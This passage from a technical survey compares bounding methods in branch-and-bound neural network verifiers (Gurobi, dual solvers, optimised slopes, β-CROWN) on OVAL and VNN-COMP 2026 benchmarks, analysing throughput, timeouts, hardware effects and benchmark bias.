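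This approach works much worse on larger networks. In the 2021 tests of BaDNB, Gurobi tried to solve the same problems as mixed-integer programs on six CPU cores, using looser intermediate bounds computed with intervals and Wong and Kolter's method. It timed out on 57% of the properties for the Base network, 38% for Wide and 25% for Deep, compared with 7%, 4% and none for BaDNB.

Even when the original problem is too large for a mixed-integer solver, a subproblem deep in the tree may be small enough, because each split makes at least one ReLU stable. With ten unstable ReLUs left, there are at most 1,024 combinations. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that came seventh in the 2026 competition, can pass individual subproblems to a mixed-integer solver under certain conditions. It is designed to let researchers easily add their own procedures for doing this. The competition scores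 are for the whole tool, so they don't show how much time is saved by passing subproblems to the solver.

The verifier in *FocusBranch* splits on which pixels change. If a subproblem fixes this choice for every pixel and the linear bound is still negative, the verifier can't split any further, so it uses a mixed-integer solver.

### Choosing a method before the search

Some verifiers try increasingly tight methods on the whole problem. NNV first samples inputs to look for a counterexample. It then tries a loose approximation of the network's possible outputs, a tighter one, and finally an exact method where possible. The verifier doesn't have to predict how hard the problem is. If each method takes ten times as long as the one before, the failed attempts add at most about 11% to the time of the last one. Trying every method in turn is less attractive within a search tree, because when a fast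 bound fails, the verifier can split the subproblem instead, which may take less time than the next method.

NNV's developers adapted the sequence to each competition benchmark, starting with the exact method for some. NeuralSAT came fourth without tuning for individual benchmarks.

BICCOS, Zhou and colleagues' method for deriving cuts from closed subproblems, does its extra work early, on a fixed schedule. It spends five rounds growing several trees, each time splitting the 50 best subproblems into 400 new ones, and it shortens cuts only during the first 40 rounds of branch and bound. A cut found early can tighten the bounds on many later subproblems in different branches, while extra solver iterations on one subproblem help only that subproblem and those below it. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* generates all its multi-neuron constraints even earlier,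 before the first split.

De Palma and colleagues (2021) concluded their work on the convex barrier by saying that future verifiers would have to recognise in advance whether a property needs tight bounds, perhaps using machine learning. In *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, Kareem (2023) studied the related question of which algorithm to use for each problem in mixed-integer verification.

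Learned choices are not always better than simple rules. De Palma and colleagues compared a trained graph neural network for choosing splits with a hand-designed rule that tests a few candidates using fast bounds. On Deep, the average time was 88 seconds with the graph neural network and 32 seconds with the rule, which also needed no training.

*FocusBranch*, from November 2026, plans its search separately for each problem. Its subproblems can leave many possible sets of changed pixels open or fix the pixels one by one. Larger subproblems cover more cases but are harder to prove. Before the search, the verifier bounds a sample of subproblems of different kinds and records how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes. It then chooses the starting point and splitting method with the lowest predicted time.

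An invented example shows how sampling can lead to the wrong plan. A verifier can start with 50 large subproblems or split them all immediately into 100 smaller ones, which it can always verify. Each bound takes 0.1 seconds. Starting with the smaller ones takes 10 seconds. Starting with the large ones takes 5 seconds plus 0.2 seconds for each failure, so it is faster only if more than half succeed. If the true success rate is 40%, it takes 11 seconds. But a sample of ten will contain six or more successes about 17% of the time, leading the verifier to pick the slower plan. The mistake adds only a second, because a small sampling error is most likely to change the choice when the plans are almost equally fast.

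When up to five pixels could change, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier verifier. These results don't isolate the effect of planning, because the earlier verifier also planned from samples and FocusBranch introduced a new way of dividing the problem.

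## Measured comparisons of loose and tight bounding

The cleanest comparison of whole searches is the 2021 test in which De Palma and colleagues changed only the method for bounding f. The methods included the fast linear bounds and the proximal dual solver described earlier, as well as Gurobi, which solved the triangle linear program exactly on six CPU cores. Every run used BaBSR's splitting rule, with 100 OVAL properties per network and a limit of one hour per property.

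### One search, three bounding methods

The last column divides the average number of subproblems by the average time, which gives the throughput.

| Network and method | Average time | Timeouts | Subproblems | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Gurobi | 1,352 s | 25% | 7,014 | 5.2 |
| Base, proximal solver | 809 s | 20% | 166,478 | 206 |
| Base, fast linear bounds | 2,418 s | 66% | 725,628 | 300 |
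| Wide, Gurobi | 1,237 s | 17% | 2,737 | 2.2 |
| Wide, proximal solver | 499 s | 10% | 80,704 | 162 |
| Wide, fast linear bounds | 3,043 s | 84% | 736,415 | 242 |
| Deep, Gurobi | 783 s | 7% | 848 | 1.1 |
| Deep, proximal solver | 207 s | 3% | 18,140 | 88 |
| Deep, fast linear bounds | 2,055 s | 53% | 382,353 | 186 |

The proximal solver was the fastest of the three on every network and timed out least. It bounded 40 to 81 times as many subproblems per second as Gurobi, but only 21 to 30 times as many per search on average. The fast linear bounds had an even higher throughput, but they were far too loose. On Base, they could bound about 1.5 times as many subproblems as the proximal solver in the same time, but their searches had already bounded 4.4 times as many on average, and two thirds of those searches were unfinished.

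Many of these subproblem counts come mostly from unfinished searches. On Base, the proximal solver's 20 timeouts account for 720 of its 809 seconds. If it worked at a steady rate, they also account for about 148,000 of its 166,478 subproblems. Throughput is more reliable because unfinished searches add to both the count and the time.

The fast bounds raised throughput by less than 50% on Base, probably because both versions spent most of their time on work they shared, mainly computing intermediate bounds. De Palma and colleagues don't break down the time per subproblem, but a later run of theirs fits this explanation. That run used the proximal solver, computed intermediate bounds only at the root, and reached 295 subproblems per second on Base, although it also used a different splitting rule.

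The team also tested two other dual solvers for the triangle relaxation, with iteration counts set so that they took roughly the same time. Supergradient ascent on the decomposition was slightly faster than the proximal solver on Base, at 776 seconds, but slower on Wide and Deep. The older Lagrangian relaxation took 813, 639 and 257 seconds on the three networks. On Wide, the proximal solver was 140 seconds faster than the Lagrangian relaxation. It had three fewer timeouts, which could account for 108 of those seconds, and it bounded 40% more subproblems per second, so tighter bounds may not be the main reason it was faster.

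### How much of the gap is hardware?

Gurobi ran on a CPU and the other methods on a GPU. Excluding timeouts, Gurobi took an average of 603 seconds per solved property on Base, and the proximal solver took 111. Gurobi took about five times as long on all three networks. If its speed grew in proportion to the number of cores, about 30 cores would have made the two roughly equal. A different choice of machine could clearly have changed the result, although real programs rarely scale that well and the two methods did not solve exactly the same properties.

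The older verifier's results also show how much the implementation matters. Wang and colleagues list an average of 2,751 seconds and 39% timeouts for BaBSR on Deep. De Palma and colleagues' version used the same bounding method and splitting rule, but spread the linear programs over six cores and moved the other steps to a GPU. It averaged 783 seconds with 7% timeouts.

The verifier of Xu and colleagues beat BaBSR even on a single CPU core without a GPU, so its advantage does not come only from hardware. On a single core, it was also competitive with a linear-programming verifier that ran a trained graph neural network on a GPU to choose splits.

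### Optimised slopes against a dual solver

Xu and colleagues compared three bounding methods under the same splitting rule. BaBSR solved linear programs, the 2020 verifier by Bunel and colleagues used Lagrangian decomposition, and Xu and colleagues' own verifier used optimised slopes. The last two ran on the same GTX 1080 Ti. Each cell gives the average time, average number of branches and share of timeouts.

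| Problems | Linear programs | Dual solver | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522.5 s, 585, 0% | 15.7 s, 1,371, 0% | 11.9 s, 2,589, 0% |
| Base, medium | 1,335.4 s, 1,471, 0% | 51.9 s, 6,482, 0.4% | 42.0 s, 9,233, 0% |
| Base, hard | 2,875.2 s, 1,843, 35.2% | 628.0 s, 91,880, 13.4% | 633.9 s, 96,755, 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,325.7 s, 455, 50.3% | 510.6 s, 45,855, 11.4% | 375.2 s, 53,481, 8.5% |
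| Deep | 2,855.2 s, 365, 54.0% | 230.1 s, 6,721, 4.4% | 81.6 s, 1,439, 1.6% |

On the easy Base problems, where every search finished, the result follows the break-even rule closely. Optimised slopes needed 1.9 times as many branches as the dual solver but handled 2.5 times as many per second, so they were about 1.3 times faster overall. On the hard Base problems, the two methods performed almost equally.

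The result was different on the Deep network, where optimised slopes were 2.8 times faster and needed 4.7 times fewer branches. The simpler method therefore seems to have had the tighter bounds there, probably because its gradient steps also tightened the intermediate bounds. Deep has five hidden layers and the other two networks have three, so loose intermediate bounds can do damage in more layers. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

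On Deep, dividing branches by time gives 18 per second for optimised slopes and 29 for the dual solver. These rates are not very informative, because timeouts account for about 58 of the 82 seconds in the average time for optimised slopes. The longest searches may also have spent much of their hour solving linear programs on the CPU.

Improving the splitting rule helped less than changing the bounding method and hardware. Using the trained graph neural network to choose splits cut the linear-programming verifier's branches on the easy Base problems from 585 to 269. The verifier still took 207 seconds, over 17 times as long as optimised slopes with the simple rule.

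### Larger networks

De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, both trained to be robust using a method called COLT. The properties required that no wrong label could outscore the correct one, for 82 images on the first network and 56 on the second. "BaBSR splits" means BaBSR's full search with the given bounding method.

| Verifier | 16,643 ReLUs: time, subproblems, solved | 49,411 ReLUs: time, subproblems, solved |
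|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, BaBSR splits | 1,314 s, 32, 61 of 82 | 1,461 s, 310, 36 of 56 |
| Proximal solver, BaBSR splits | 842 s, 17,979, 64 of 82 | 1,249 s, 55,653, 37 of 56 |
| BaDNB | 211 s, 2,064, 78 of 82 | 667 s, 17,255, 48 of 56 |

On the first network, Gurobi needed about 40 seconds per subproblem. The proximal solver bounded roughly 860 times as many subproblems per second but solved only three more properties. On the second network, it bounded 210 times as many per second and solved one more property. In a complete binary tree, 860 times as many subproblems adds about ten layers of splits, and some of those layers only make up for the looser bounds. The proximal solver was much faster on the properties that both solved. Excluding timeouts, it averaged 66 seconds on the first network and 42 on the second, compared with 527 and 273 for Gurobi.

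BaDNB solved 14 and 11 more properties than the proximal solver in BaBSR's search, although it bounded about half as many subproblems per second. The test doesn't show which of BaDNB's adaptive iterations, splitting rule or intermediate bounds helped most on the COLT networks.

The same experiment included VeriNet, a branch-and-bound verifier that ran on an eight-core CPU in the 2020 competition. It solved 63 and 37 properties, about as many as the proximal solver with BaBSR's splits. VeriNet had only five minutes per property, but De Palma and colleagues recorded each timeout as a full hour, which inflates its average time of 846 seconds on the first network.

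Average time and number solved can also rank tools differently. On the OVAL Base network, ERAN, which combines linear bounds with linear and integer programming, averaged 806 seconds on a 14-core CPU, while BaDNB averaged 309. But with an hour allowed for each property, ERAN timed out on 5% of the properties and BaDNB on 7%.

### β-CROWN against tighter relaxations

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with verifiers from earlier papers on the same OVAL properties. All three methods in the table use BaBSR's splitting rule. Active Set adds constraints tighter than the triangle relaxation. The last number in each cell is the throughput per second.

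| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set | 382 s, 7% timeouts, 31 | 166 s, 3% timeouts, 13 | 190 s, 2% timeouts, 13 |
| Optimised slopes | 695 s, 17% timeouts, 172 | 496 s, 9% timeouts, 162 | 106 s, 1% timeouts, 23 |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% timeouts, 2,254 | 118 s, 3% timeouts, 1,841 | 6 s, no timeouts, 33 |

β-CROWN had more than 70 times the throughput of Active Set on Base and 137 times on Wide. The number of unsolved properties hardly changed, falling from seven to six on Base and staying at three on Wide. The large difference was on the other properties. Without timeouts, β-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds on each of these networks, compared with 140 and 60 for Active Set. On this benchmark, fast bounds were much better for properties that either method could prove, but the tighter relaxation did about as well on the hardest ones.

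Even that conclusion depends on the hardware, because Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' results from their authors or from the 2020 competition. β-CROWN ran on an RTX 3090 and Active Set on the much older Titan Xp. A newer GPU may also explain part of β-CROWN's higher throughput than optimised slopes alone, since split multipliers only add work to each subproblem and can't be the reason. On Deep, β-CROWN's throughput looks low because the average search needed only 205 branches and the work at the root took much of the six seconds.

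With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN took less time on average than BaDNB: 118 seconds instead of 309 on Base, 78 instead of 166 on Wide, and 5.7 instead of 10.5 on Deep. On Deep, it needed 41 branches instead of 368. There, as in Xu and colleagues' results, β-CROWN's linear bounds were no looser in practice than those from BaDNB's dual solver, probably because its intermediate bounds were better.

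Wang and colleagues also compared splitting with methods that compute very tight bounds without splitting. SDP-FO solves a semidefinite relaxation on a GPU, and PRIMA uses multi-neuron constraints. β-CROWN ran branch and bound but stopped early if it found no proof. The table shows the share of images each method proved robust for four of the seven networks, with average times where available. The last column gives the share of images that an attack failed to break, which no verifier can exceed.

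| Network | CROWN, no splitting | PRIMA | SDP-FO | β-CROWN | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 44.5%, 136 s | 43.4% | 70.5%, 21 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5%, 0.5 s | 38.0%, 344 s | 32.8% | 46.5%, 32 s | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5%, 0.6 s | 41.5%, 4.8 s | 39.6% | 44.0%, 5.8 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5%, 0.4 s | 37.5%, 34 s | 39.6% | 41.5%, 50 s | 53.0% |

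SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image, so Wang and colleagues quoted its published results instead of rerunning it. β-CROWN verified the most images on all seven networks. Its lead over SDP-FO was 27 percentage points on the MNIST network but only about 2 on CNN-A-Mix. These results favour splitting with fairly loose bounds over tightening a single bound for hours. They don't show how a semidefinite bound would perform inside a branch-and-bound search, because nobody ran SDP-FO with splitting.

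### Properties chosen by difficulty

OVAL's designers used BaBSR to set the difficulty of their problems, and Xu and colleagues' difficulty classes also depend on it. BaBSR solved the easy problems within 800 seconds and the medium ones in 800 to 2,400, and needed longer for the hard ones. This selection affects every comparison with BaBSR. A property may be in the hard class because it is hard for any verifier, or because BaBSR's bounds or splits suit it badly. In the second case, other verifiers will look better than BaBSR.

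The one-hour limit, by contrast, makes BaBSR look faster than it is on hard problems. Xu and colleagues' verifier was 44 times faster than BaBSR on the easy Base problems but only 4.5 times faster on the hard ones. Much of that drop comes from the limit, which cut off 35% of BaBSR's runs and 13% of their verifier's.

OVAL may also favour fast bounds because all three of its networks were trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which optimizes for tight linear bounds. The networks have only 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs. A ranking on OVAL therefore need not hold for networks with ordinary training or with millions of parameters.

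Challenging Certified Training, a newer benchmark in the 2026 competition, has a similar bias, this time against α,β-CROWN. Kaulen chose its 60 properties by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, and included 18 that it had failed to finish within 1,000 seconds. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still solved the most properties in the competition, with 38, followed by Vibecheck with 33 and NeuralSAT with 20.

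### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP reduces the hardware problem by letting each team choose among machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, and another has 32 virtual CPUs and an Nvidia A10G. The eight best tools in the main track all used the A10G machine.

| Tool | Score | Main ways of computing bounds |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | backward linear bounds with optimised slopes and split multipliers |
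| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets, integer programs |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | abstraction and linear programs, with learned conflicts |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | star sets |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | zonotopes |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | backward linear bounds |
| n2v | 984.5 | star sets, zonotopes, ranges |

A zonotope describes the possible values of a layer as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with each weight between −1 and 1. A star set also puts linear constraints on the weights, which makes it more accurate, but bounding a neuron then usually requires solving a linear program. NNV used the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees and ran everything else on the CPU, so choosing a GPU machine doesn't prove that a tool relied on the GPU.

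Two entries near the bottom allow a rough comparison of very loose bounds with somewhat tighter ones. Agate split the input box and used interval bounds, mostly on a GPU. SuperSimple used linear bounds on a CPU and never split. Agate proved 254 properties, all on four benchmarks whose networks have at most 100 inputs, while SuperSimple proved 544. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple 54. On malbeware, whose networks classify images of malware and have about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 and Agate none. Agate is an early version, and its total score of zero came from a bug in how it reported counterexamples. Still, the results fit the idea that splitting the input box can make up for loose interval bounds only when there are few inputs.

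On vit_2023, a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's team describes a general framework for abstract execution and batched branch and bound, but doesn't explain why ACT did better on these networks. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so many of the extra claims were accepted without another tool confirming them. On two other benchmarks, the organisers judged ten of ACT's answers incorrect.

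nnenum, which uses star sets and linear programs on a CPU, shared first place on collins_rul_cnn and linearizenn by solving every property. Seven tools did so on the first benchmark and nine on the second, so both are too easy to separate the leading methods. SobolBox also got full marks on linearizenn, although it computes no valid lower bounds. It samples inputs and searches for the network's extreme outputs, and its developer calls its claims that a property holds unsound.

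The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of bounding. α,β-CROWN, the top tool, beat second-placed Vibecheck by 65 points, and 39 of those came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where no tool proved any property. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, so more than half of the gap between them came from finding counterexamples. Vibecheck also combines so many methods that its score would be hard to credit to any one of them.

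NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of errors. The organisers counted 94 of its results as incorrect or as missing a counterexample. Each one took 150 points off its benchmark score, while a correct answer adds 10. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have gained about 140 points in the final ranking and overtaken PyRAT.

The ranking also depends on which networks a tool supports. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000 points and third-placed PyRAT scored 995. Bright solved more properties on tinyimagenet (140 to 110), and PyRAT solved more on safenlp (1,047 to 937).

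Tools earn no points for speed within the time limit, but their running times differed greatly. On many of the easier ACAS Xu properties, nnenum finished in about 0.2 seconds and α,β-CROWN in about 1.4, not counting startup. On two of the harder ones, nnenum took 67 and 68 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 13 and 4. Both tools proved all 139 of the ACAS Xu properties that hold, so they earned the same points for them.
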